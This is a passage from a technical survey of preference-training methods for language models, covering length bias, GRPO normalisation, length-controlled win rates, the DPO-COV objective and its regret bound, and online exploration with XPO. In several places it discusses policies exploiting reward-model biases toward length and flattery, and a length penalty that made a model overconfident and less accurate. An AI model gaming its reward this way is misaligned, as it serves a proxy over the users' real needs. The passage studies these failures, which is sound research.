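These figures imply that substantial length bias remained. Labellers preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. By our calculation, the longer response scored higher in 78% of pairs under the ordinary reward model and in 73% under ODIN's quality score. The correlation can still be near zero because it pools responses to different prompts, whereas a policy exploits differences between responses to the same prompt.

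ODIN still produced better policies than a simple length penalty. At each of three matched lengths, eight students comparing answers to 60 prompts preferred the ODIN models. The students' guidelines included brevity as a criterion, but matching the lengths limits how much this could have favoured either method. The researchers also ran fewer experiments with the penalty because they had limited computing power.

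Causal methods are meant to make the reward insensitive to features that should not affect it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularisation term to reward-model training and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. With a stronger term, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher. The developer still has to choose that strength, and so indirectly decides how much length should count.

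Calibration methods correct a finished reward model. One uses LOESS, a method for fitting smooth curves, to estimate how rewards vary with length, and then removes the trend. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested this method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all responses. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher after the correction. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to pick the best of several responses, the length-controlled win rate rose for two models and fell for two others.

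### When a penalty creates another bias

A length penalty can also push the policy towards a different flaw. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 units of reward per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times.

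| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. A plausible explanation is that expressions of doubt use tokens and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a policy penalised for length drops the doubt first. The experiment used one small model, and a milder penalty might do less harm.

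Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot detect this problem in general. They construct four cases that have the same true reward, learned reward, length correction and test data, and differ only in the reference policy. Every score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. But after training, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but gains a new bias, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse through overcorrection.

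To tell these outcomes apart, an evaluator has to compare policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both true quality and other features that might have changed. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with two or more reference policies. None of the 30 published bias-correction works they surveyed reported enough to establish a clean improvement. Even a full test would miss changes in features that the evaluator didn't measure.

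### Length bias in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward with an automatic check of the answer. Labellers' taste for length then plays no part, but the training loss can introduce a length bias of its own. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces one such bias to GRPO's practice of dividing each response's loss by its length. If we leave out the clipping that limits the size of each update, the policy's gradient for a group of $G$ responses is

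$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x).$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the response's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The policy trains as if its reward were $A_i/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the response's length in tokens. For a correct answer with $A_i=1$, this is 0.005 at 200 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, so the policy learns to keep correct answers short. For a wrong answer with $A_i=-1$, the values are −0.005 and −0.001, so it learns to make wrong answers longer.

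Several experiments fit this account. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that harder problems produce more wrong answers, which increases the pressure towards length. The loss may therefore cause some of the growth in length that researchers have taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

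Changing the normalisation removes this incentive without a length penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant that drops the division by length and by the group's standard deviation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this makes the gradients noisier. The DAPO algorithm divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. Developers who use PPO should also check their code, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division by response length in several open-source implementations, although PPO's objective does not include it.

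The bias does not explain every result obtained with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and on incorrect responses, and its conclusions about performance still held with the corrected variant. These analyses describe the direction of the gradient and do not bound the regret of the trained policy.

### How length-controlled win rates work

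Evaluations need their own correction, because language-model judges also favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\left(\theta+\varphi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)+\psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

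Here $\theta$ is the tested model's general quality, $\Delta$ is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across questions. The number $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult question $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi$ describes how the tested model responds to that difficulty. The hyperbolic tangent levels off, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the 805 questions with the length term set to zero.

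The correction reduces the influence of length but does not remove it. When the researchers asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The length-controlled rate of an older GPT-4 model still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Differences of a few points between training methods, such as those in the SimPO table, could therefore partly reflect length.

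The regression also needs a mixture of longer and shorter answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model's answers always exceed the baseline's by several standard deviations, $\tanh(\Delta/s)$ is close to 1 on every question, and the regression cannot separate $\varphi$ from $\theta$. The method penalises large values of $\varphi$, so it would attribute much of the length effect to the model's quality.

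That restriction on $\varphi$ guards against a different trick, in which a developer cuts off weak answers so that the regression attributes their losses to length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this trick turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% without the restriction and 12.2% with it.

Even a perfect length correction would hide some information a developer needs. If two models are otherwise equal and one gains 0.8 in log-odds from longer answers, its raw win rate is 69% and its length-controlled rate is 50%. The length-controlled rate is the same whether the extra text was padding or a useful explanation, and it doesn't measure how much users have to read. A developer should also report average length, or compare models at several matched lengths, as the ODIN experiments did. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead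 matches the length of the reference answers to that of the tested model's answers, which assumes that an answer can be just as good at any length.

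## Treating all three failures in one objective

Corruption, overoptimisation and verbosity can worsen one another, which is a reason to treat them together. DPO-COV, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2025, combines a remedy for each in one loss. It takes its noise terms from R³M, its SFT term from Liu and colleagues, and its length penalty from Park and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, most earlier methods treated only one failure, and the few broader ones needed several reward models and had no guarantee for the trained policy.

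### The objective with an explicit reward

Chen and colleagues first write an RLHF version, RLHF-COV, and then turn it into a DPO-style loss. Both versions use the same noise model. If pair $i$ contains the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the chance that the recorded label favours $y_1$ is

$$\sigma\big(r^*(x_i,y_1)-r^*(x_i,y_2)+\xi_i^*\big).$$

The noise $\xi_i^*$ is zero for an honest label. If $y_1$ is better by 1 unit of reward, honest labellers prefer it 73% of the time. Reversing the label lowers the chance that $y_1$ is marked as preferred to 27%, which corresponds to a noise of −2. In general, reversing the label of a pair with a true margin of $m$ takes noise of size $2m$.

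The fit to the labels is the same as in R³M:

$$\mathcal L_\lambda(r,\xi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_w)-r(x_i,y_l)+\xi_i\big)+\lambda|\xi_i|\Big].$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the estimated noise, which is positive when it makes the observed label more likely. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty for attributing a label to noise instead of adjusting the reward.

Length enters through the value of a policy, which includes a charge of $\omega$ per token and is measured relative to a baseline policy:

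$$V(\pi,r)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\omega|y|\big)-\big(r(x,y')-\omega|y'|\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

RLHF-COV combines the two parts:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R,\;\xi}\;\Big\{\mathcal L_\lambda(r,\xi)+\eta\,\max_\pi V(\pi,r)\Big\}.$$

The part with $\eta$ makes the objective pessimistic. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, it favours one under which even the best policy gains little over the baseline.

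### From RLHF-COV to DPO-COV

Proposition 1 in the paper eliminates two of the three unknowns, the policy and the noise estimates, so only the reward remains to be found. For a fixed reward $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ is the one from length-regularised DPO, and the best noise estimates are those of R³M, $\xi_i=\max\{m_\lambda-m_i,\,0\}$, where $m_i$ is the margin of pair $i$ under $r$ and $m_\lambda=\log(1/\lambda-1)$.

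The next step writes the reward in terms of the policy, as $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\omega|y|$. With this choice the normaliser of $\pi_r$ equals 1 for every prompt. The length charge also cancels from the value of the best policy, which becomes

$$-\beta\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right].$$

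The pessimistic part is therefore an SFT loss in which length plays no role. Chen and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as samples from the baseline, as Liu and colleagues did, and arrive at the DPO-COV loss:

$$\min_\pi\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell_\lambda(m_i)-\eta\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x_i)\Big],$$

$$m_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_i)}+\omega\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big).$$

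The function $\ell_\lambda$ is R³M's capped loss, which is a straight line of slope $-\lambda$ below $m_\lambda$.

Proposition 2 proves that the two versions are equivalent. A policy is optimal for DPO-COV exactly when it forms an optimal solution of RLHF-COV together with some reward and some noise estimates. That reward is the one given above, up to a constant for each prompt. Setting $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=\omega=0$ recovers the equivalence of ordinary RLHF and DPO. Like that earlier result, the proposition is about exact optima. It also applies to the version of the problem in which training picks the reward before the policy, so it doesn't undo the swap that weakened the guarantee for DPO+SFT.

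The algorithm adds little to ordinary DPO. For each pair, the developer computes the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference policy, adds the length term to the margin, applies the capped loss and subtracts the small SFT term. The noise estimates follow from the margins, so the developer has no extra variables to train or store. Setting $\lambda=1$, $\eta=0$ or $\omega=0$ switches off the corresponding remedy.

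### The loss for one pair

The worked DPO example can show how much each part contributes. Training had raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 nats, to −115, and lowered the rejected response's by 2. Suppose also that the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. One setting used in the experiments is $\beta=0.05$, $\lambda=0.7$ and $\eta=\omega=0.0005$.

The probability ratios contribute $0.05\times(5+2)=0.35$ to the margin and the length term contributes $0.0005\times100=0.05$. The total of 0.40 is above $m_\lambda=-0.85$, so the estimated noise is zero and the preference part of the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.40)=0.513$. The SFT part adds $0.0005\times0.05\times115=0.003$. The table also shows the loss for a reversed label and for $\lambda=0.1$, the other value used in the experiments.

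| | Correct label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Estimated noise, $\lambda=0.7$ | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss, $\lambda=0.7$ | 0.516 | 0.916 |
| Push on the margin, $\lambda=0.7$ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Estimated noise, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| Total loss, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.288 | 0.368 |
| Push on the margin, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At $\lambda=0.7$, the method treats even the reversed label as sound. The noise estimate becomes positive only when the policy disagrees with the label by more than 0.85, which at $\beta=0.05$ requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 17 nats (ignoring length). Every pair starts with a margin near zero, which at $\lambda=0.1$ gives an estimated noise of about 2.2. That estimate falls to zero only after the policy has moved 44 nats in the label's favour. Until then, all pairs push the policy equally hard, whether or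 not their labels are plausible.

At these settings, the SFT term raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a force of $\eta\beta=0.000025$, about 800 times weaker than the force from the preference part in the first column. If the SFT term were stronger, two of the remedies would conflict. The cap limits how far a suspicious label can move the margin, but the SFT term still trains the model to imitate the response that this label marks as preferred. It does so at full strength, because Chen and colleagues do not reduce the SFT term for pairs with a high noise estimate.

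### The regret bound

Theorem 1 bounds regret in a value that includes the charges for length and for distance from the reference policy:

$$J_{\beta,\omega}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)-\omega|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

It has five conditions:

- The pairs are independent draws from one distribution, with labels that follow the noisy Bradley-Terry model above.
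- The reward class $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, and all its rewards lie between 0 and $R$.
- The data cover the policy that maximises $J_{\beta,\omega}$. For some finite $G$ and every candidate reward, the average error in comparing that policy with the baseline is at most $G$ times the root-mean-square error on the data.
- The class $\mathcal R$ is convex.
- The developer chooses $\lambda$ between $\sigma(R)$ and 1, and sets

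$$\eta=\frac{2}{3+e^R}\sqrt{\frac{\|\xi^*\|_1+5\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\|\xi^*\|_1$ is the total noise, the sum of the sizes of all the $\xi_i^*$, and $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the reward class at a distance of $1/n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that solves the DPO-COV problem satisfies

$$\max_\pi J_{\beta,\omega}(\pi)-J_{\beta,\omega}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;(G^2+1)\,(3+e^R)\sqrt{\frac{\|\xi^*\|_1+5\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

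The proof follows the one for DPO+SFT, with an extra step for noise. A candidate reward that is far from the truth should fit the labels worse than the true reward does, and this difference in fit limits its error. Noise can hide part of the difference. Chen and colleagues show that a noise of $\xi$ changes the squared gap between two predicted label probabilities by at most $|\xi|/2$, so the total amount hidden is at most proportional to $\|\xi^*\|_1$. The rest of the proof balances this amount against the coverage coefficient.

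If the total noise grows no faster than $\log n$, regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues say that this matches the best known rates for pessimistic DPO-type methods on clean data without a length penalty. This is correct if the size of the reward class is treated the same way for both. They also tighten Liu and colleagues' factor of $(1+e^R)^2$ to $3+e^R$.

Several conditions are hard to meet in practice. The paper points out that any network fits the framework if the reward class consists of the implicit rewards of the network's own policies, but that class must also be convex, which is doubtful for language models. The required $\eta$ depends on the total noise, which nobody knows. The theorem uses the true average of the SFT term over the baseline policy, whereas the algorithm uses the average over the data set. A lemma in the appendix bounds the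 gap, but the proof of the theorem doesn't use it.

### Why the estimated noise is always zero

The theorem's condition $\lambda\ge\sigma(R)$ makes the estimated noise zero for every pair and every policy in the class, which the paper does not discuss. The estimated noise is positive only for pairs with a margin below $m_\lambda=\log(1/\lambda-1)$, and under this condition $m_\lambda$ is at most $-R$. Rewards in the class lie between 0 and $R$, so no margin can be below $-R$.

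For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ must be at least 0.73. The cap then applies only to margins below −1, which can't occur with these rewards. The loss is therefore the same as with $\lambda=1$, which turns off the noise terms.

So the bound covers corrupted labels in the sense that the method tolerates a limited amount of noise without correction. It does not show that estimating the noise helps. The theorem for R³M has the same limitation. A proof that the noise terms are useful would have to allow a smaller $\lambda$ and give a better bound than the one for $\lambda=1$.

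The length penalty needs no new proof either. As the previous section showed, it is equivalent to replacing the reference policy with one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\omega|y|/\beta}$. The same replacement turns $J_{\beta,\omega}$ into the ordinary KL-penalised value, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. At the settings the theorem allows, DPO-COV is therefore DPO+SFT with a reference policy tilted towards short answers. Liu and colleagues' theorem for DPO+SFT holds for any reference policy, so it already covers this case when the labels are clean.

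Theorem 1 usefully adds tolerance to noise. Bukharin and colleagues bounded only the error of the learned reward, while Chen and colleagues bound the regret of the policy. Chen and colleagues also drop the assumption that all but a few labels are free of noise. For example, if each of 7,000 pairs has a noise of 0.001, the total noise is only 7, although no label is clean. The bound depends on the coverage of a single policy. Unlike the bound for SquareχPO, it does not require the reference policy to have generated the responses, but it does require a convex class, which SquareχPO does not.

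### How much noise the bound allows

A total noise of about $\log n$ is very little. For $n=7{,}000$, roughly the size of the data set in the experiments, the logarithm is 8.9. Reversing the label of a pair with a margin of 1 adds 2 units of noise, so if the constant in front of the logarithm is 1, the limit allows about four reversed labels among 7,000 pairs and about nine among 70 million. A larger constant would allow more, but the number could still grow only logarithmically.

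If the total noise grows faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than $n$, the bound still shrinks, but at a lower rate. For instance, with a total noise of $\sqrt n$, regret falls as $n^{-1/4}$.

The table gives the bound for rewards between 0 and 1, 7,000 pairs, 1,000 candidate rewards, $G=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. All reversed pairs have a margin of 1. A finite set of candidates is not convex, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

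| Reversed labels | Share of the data | Total noise | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.06% | 8 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 200 | 2.2 |
| 1,750 | 25% | 3,500 | 8.1 |

Even with clean labels, the bound is almost as large as the whole reward range. With a quarter of the labels reversed, it is eight times as large. More data of the same quality would hardly help, because the total noise would still be $n/2$ and the noise part of the bound would stay at $(G^2+1)(3+e)\sqrt{1/2}$, which is at least 4 for any coverage. These figures assume that the developer knows the total noise and sets $\eta$ accordingly. With the $\eta$ that suits clean labels, the same proof gives a bound of about 35 in the last row.

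If a constant fraction $\alpha$ of labels is reversed, the noise part of the bound grows with $\sqrt\alpha$, as in the bound of Zhou and colleagues for data without uniform coverage. Unlike that bound, Theorem 1 covers only labels that are random once the noise is fixed, which excludes an adversary who reads the data before corrupting labels. A label certain to be wrong would need infinite noise, which would make the bound infinite.

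The bound is too pessimistic for uniform random flips at a known rate, since rDPO can correct for them. DPO-COV does not use the flip rate, and its guarantee is no stronger for random flips than for other noise of the same total size.

### The settings in the experiments

Chen and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K preference data. They trained for two epochs with $\beta=0.05$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and chose the other settings by grid search on held-out preference data.

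The paper gives conflicting settings for the same results. Its main table lists $\lambda=0.7$ for DPO-COV and $\lambda=0.1$ for the variant with noise terms only, but the corresponding table in the appendix swaps the two values, so one of the tables must be wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which is right, because the two values produce very different methods, as the worked pair shows.

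Neither value matches the theorem well. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 is outside the permitted range for every possible reward, because $\sigma(R)$ is never below one half. A $\lambda$ of 0.7 is permitted only if $R\le\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. Labellers would then prefer the better response at most 70% of the time, even in the clearest cases.

The experiments also use a much smaller $\eta$ than the theorem does. For $\lambda=0.7$, clean labels, $\delta=0.05$ and only one candidate reward, the theorem's formula gives at least 0.017, 35 times the 0.0005 used in the experiments. With 1,000 candidates it gives at least 0.032. At $\eta=0.0005$, the same proof yields a bound of at least 8.6, ten times the largest permitted reward range. A small $\eta$ may still work better in practice, but the theorem then doesn't usefully explain why the method works.

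### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

The experiments compare DPO-COV with ordinary DPO and with versions that each contain only one remedy. In a second run, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random. The table gives length-controlled win rates against a version of GPT-4 and average answer lengths (probably in characters, AlpacaEval's usual unit).

| Method | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 25% reversed | Length, original labels | Length, 25% reversed |
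|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 7.61% | 6.50% | 700 | 746 |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% | 6.38% | 706 | 747 |
| Noise terms only | 7.04% | 6.80% | 671 | 743 |
| DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% | 709 | 742 |
| SFT term only | 5.50% | 5.92% | 711 | 746 |
| Starting model | 4.92% | 4.92% | 747 | 747 |

DPO-COV has the highest win rate with the original labels, but the differences are too small to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it is important to treat all three failures at once. On 805 questions, its lead of 0.31 points over the version with only a length penalty corresponds to two or three questions, and its lead over DPO to about 11.

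If each length-controlled win rate behaves like a simple share of questions won, its standard error is about 0.9 points. The difference between two independent win rates then has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is as large as DPO-COV's lead over DPO. The error is smaller if both models tend to win the same questions, but DPO-COV would have to win about 80% of the questions that DPO wins for its lead to reach two standard errors. Its lead of 2.7 points over the starting model is more convincing, because it exceeds two standard errors even if the win rates are independent. None of these estimates includes variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one result per method.

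The results also don't show that all three parts are necessary. Chen and colleagues did not test any version with exactly two remedies. The SFT term alone did worse than plain DPO with both sets of labels, so the noise terms and length penalty together might have done as well as the full method. DPO-COV also had a tuning advantage, because its grid search could vary three settings, while the single-remedy versions had one each and DPO had none.

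With 25% of labels reversed, the version with only noise terms ranks first and DPO-COV second. Chen and colleagues describe both as more robust than the others, but DPO-COV's lead over the length-only version is about one question. DPO-COV also drops further from its result on the original labels than any other method, by 1.1 points compared with 0.3 for DPO. The SFT-only version improves by 0.4 points, which is hard to explain except by chance. The experiment may be unable to detect differences in robustness.

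A likely reason is that training changed the models very little. Liu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Gemma-7B on the same preference data, and their DPO model reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.4%, more than twice the 6.3% here. A learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ is common for training all of a model's weights, but adapters usually need a rate about ten times higher. If the policy stayed close to its starting point, few margins would have reached −0.85, and a cap at $\lambda=0.7$ would have had almost no effect.

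Verbosity did not occur in this experiment, as every method produced shorter answers than the starting model. Ordinary DPO shortened them by 5%. Adding the length penalty to DPO shortened answers by a further 3 units on the original labels but lengthened them by 5 on the partly reversed ones. The version with only noise terms, which has no length penalty, produced the shortest answers. A fair test of the penalty would need a setting in which DPO lengthens answers, like that of Park and colleagues.

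The experiment did not test overoptimisation either. Training stopped after two epochs, and the paper does not report win rates for longer training or smaller values of $\beta$, as Huang and colleagues did for χPO. The experiment deliberately produced only one of the three failures, label corruption.

### Results on mathematics and science questions

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, ARC and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA's harder and more reliable questions.

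| Method | GSM8K | ARC, easier | ARC, harder | GPQA, main | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 46.8% | 72.5% | 49.3% | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| Length penalty only | 44.5% | 72.3% | 46.2% | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| Noise terms only | 46.3% | 72.1% | 47.4% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| DPO | 45.3% | 71.9% | 46.5% | 26.1% | 34.9% |
| SFT term only | 45.2% | 72.1% | 46.2% | 23.9% | 28.4% |
| Starting model | 42.4% | 71.7% | 45.1% | 28.4% | 26.3% |

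DPO-COV leads in four of the five columns. This is better evidence for the combination than the AlpacaEval results, although the margins are again modest. On the harder ARC questions, it beats DPO by 2.8 points, or 33 of 1,172 questions, with a standard error of about 2 points if the two scores are independent. On GSM8K, its lead over DPO is 20 of 1,319 problems.

The GPQA results are much less informative. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, and most of the models are close to that. Ordinary DPO leads on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points, but that is only 7 of 198 questions, well within the sampling error. On the main set, ordinary DPO scored only 26%, and the starting model beat every trained model except DPO-COV.

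These results also do not reproduce the 4.6-point gain over DPO on GSM8K that Liu and colleagues found with the SFT term. Here, the version with only an SFT term scores almost the same as DPO. Liu and colleagues averaged the term over tokens in that experiment, which may explain the difference.

No one seems to have independently replicated DPO-COV yet. A useful replication would train long enough for DPO to show each failure, include the versions with two remedies, and repeat every run several times. It would also report how many pairs receive a non-zero noise estimate, because readers need that number to tell whether the noise terms were active.

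### Later methods for noisy labels

Much of the later work treats label noise in more detail. In the same month as DPO-COV, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) presented DPO-PRO in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. The method guards against errors in the estimated preference probabilities with almost no extra computation. They show that it amounts to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. This addresses a weakness of the noise terms in DPO-COV, which turn near-ties into confident preferences when $\lambda$ is low. They report that DPO-PRO is more robust to noise than existing DPO variants on standard benchmarks and in a public health task.

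*PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most methods keep the direction of a label fixed, although some labels should be reversed and others carry no information about which response is better. DPO-COV also keeps the direction fixed. Its noise estimate can weaken a suspicious label, but the gradient still pushes the policy towards the response that the label favours. If neither response is better, the right margin is zero, but DPO-COV cannot assign that margin from a single label.

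*PORT* (2026) gives each token its own weight because a wrong label does not make every token in a response equally misleading. It also allows the noise to depend on the pair, whereas rDPO assumes uniform flips. The paper proves an upper bound on the bias that noise introduces into the gradient. Unlike Theorem 1, this bound on the error in each update does not by itself limit the regret of the final policy.

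Combining the three remedies does not correct every bias in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite research which found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of whether people preferred a response. DPO-COV penalises length but not flattery, and its SFT term trains the model to imitate flattering answers if labellers preferred them. The DPO-COV experiments did not measure this effect.

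Lamparth and colleagues also cite work in which two length corrections, balancing the lengths in the data and giving the reward model a separate output for length, reduced the correlation between reward and length. But the corrections also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. A developer who tries DPO-COV should therefore include prompts that need long answers in the evaluation, and compare the results with those at $\omega=0$.

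## Collecting new preferences during training

The methods described so far train offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. In online training, the developer repeatedly generates responses with the current model, obtains labels for them and trains on the enlarged data set. Labellers therefore see the current model's responses, which can expose mistakes that a fixed data set does not reveal.

### From pessimism to optimism

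With fixed data, the reward of a response that appears in no preference pair stays unknown, so a pessimistic method avoids that response. Online, the developer can generate the response and ask for a label, so an optimistic method favours uncertain responses while it collects data. The new label improves the policy if the response is good, and discourages the response in later rounds if it is bad. In Barla and colleagues' two-response example, an optimistic method would try the response that a pessimistic one avoids.

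The proof of the offline bound shows why the sign changes. Regret arises when the learned reward overrates the trained policy or underrates the comparison policy. Offline, overrating is the greater danger because there is no new evidence to correct it, and pessimism removes this danger. Online, new labels on the trained policy's own responses tend to correct overrating. Underrating tends to persist because the policy rarely generates responses that the learned reward underrates. Optimism guards against this by favouring rewards under which some policy would do very well.

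The four-response problem from the discussion of the SFT term shows how overrating corrects itself. DPO had adopted a mistaken reward and gave the bad response 94% of the time. If the developer now compares the DPO policy's responses with the reference policy's, we calculate that about 24 new labels typically make the true reward 20 times as likely as the mistaken one.

### When ordinary sampling misses a good response

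The simplest online method, online DPO, samples both responses from the current policy, adds the labelled pair to the data and minimises the ordinary DPO loss again. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because it relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses, and proves that it can fail even with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO has a constant probability of keeping its regret above $1/8$ for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

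The failure occurs when the reference policy almost never gives the better response. Suppose that response has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the better one once in 100,000 attempts. With $\beta=0.05$, the best policy would almost always give the better response, and its value would be 0.42 after the KL penalty. Online DPO generates two responses per round, so it would take about 50,000 rounds on average to produce the better one once. Until then, every pair contains two copies of the worse response, and the labels provide no information.

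A large $\beta$ makes this problem milder, because the KL penalty lets a response become at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. For $R=\beta=1$, that limit is only 2.7. Deliberate exploration therefore matters most when the developer wants the model to move far from its starting point.

### One round of XPO

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, adds one term to online DPO. Each round has four steps:

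1. Draw a prompt $x$ and generate one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy.
2. Ask a labeller which response is better.
3. Add the labelled pair to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy on the enlarged data set by minimising the loss below.

With $m_i$ as the implicit-reward margin of pair $i$, the loss after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big[-\log\sigma(m_i)+\eta\beta\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

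After the last round, the developer keeps the policy with the highest penalised value, which validation data can help to estimate.

The extra term is the SFT term of DPO+SFT with its sign reversed. It lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses and leaves more probability for others. This is optimistic because it favours rewards under which the best policy gains a lot over the reference policy. For a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy, $-\beta\log\big(\pi_r(\tilde y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)\big)$ equals the penalised value of the best policy for reward $r$ minus the reward of $\tilde y$, so making $\tilde y$ less likely increases this difference.

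In the two-response example, the DPO part of the loss favours neither response at first, so the extra term shifts probability to the rare one. The next pairs compare the two responses, and their labels become the main influence on the policy. Once there are many labels, the extra term raises the modelled chance that labellers prefer the rare response by at most $\eta$. For a reward range of 1, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 candidate policies, the setting in the theorem makes $\eta$ about 0.002 if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, which is too small to override a clear preference in the labels.

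### Coverability and the regret bound

Offline bounds depend on how well the existing data cover a policy. The bound for XPO depends instead on how well the best possible data could cover all the candidate policies. This number is the coverability coefficient of the policy class $\Pi$:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The infimum ranges over every distribution $\mu$ of responses, including those the developer doesn't know how to sample from. Suppose the class contains only the reference policy, which answers in verse 1% of the time, and a policy that always answers in verse. The reference policy covers the verse policy badly, with a coefficient of 100. An equal mixture of the two policies covers both within a factor of 2, so the coverability coefficient is about 2.

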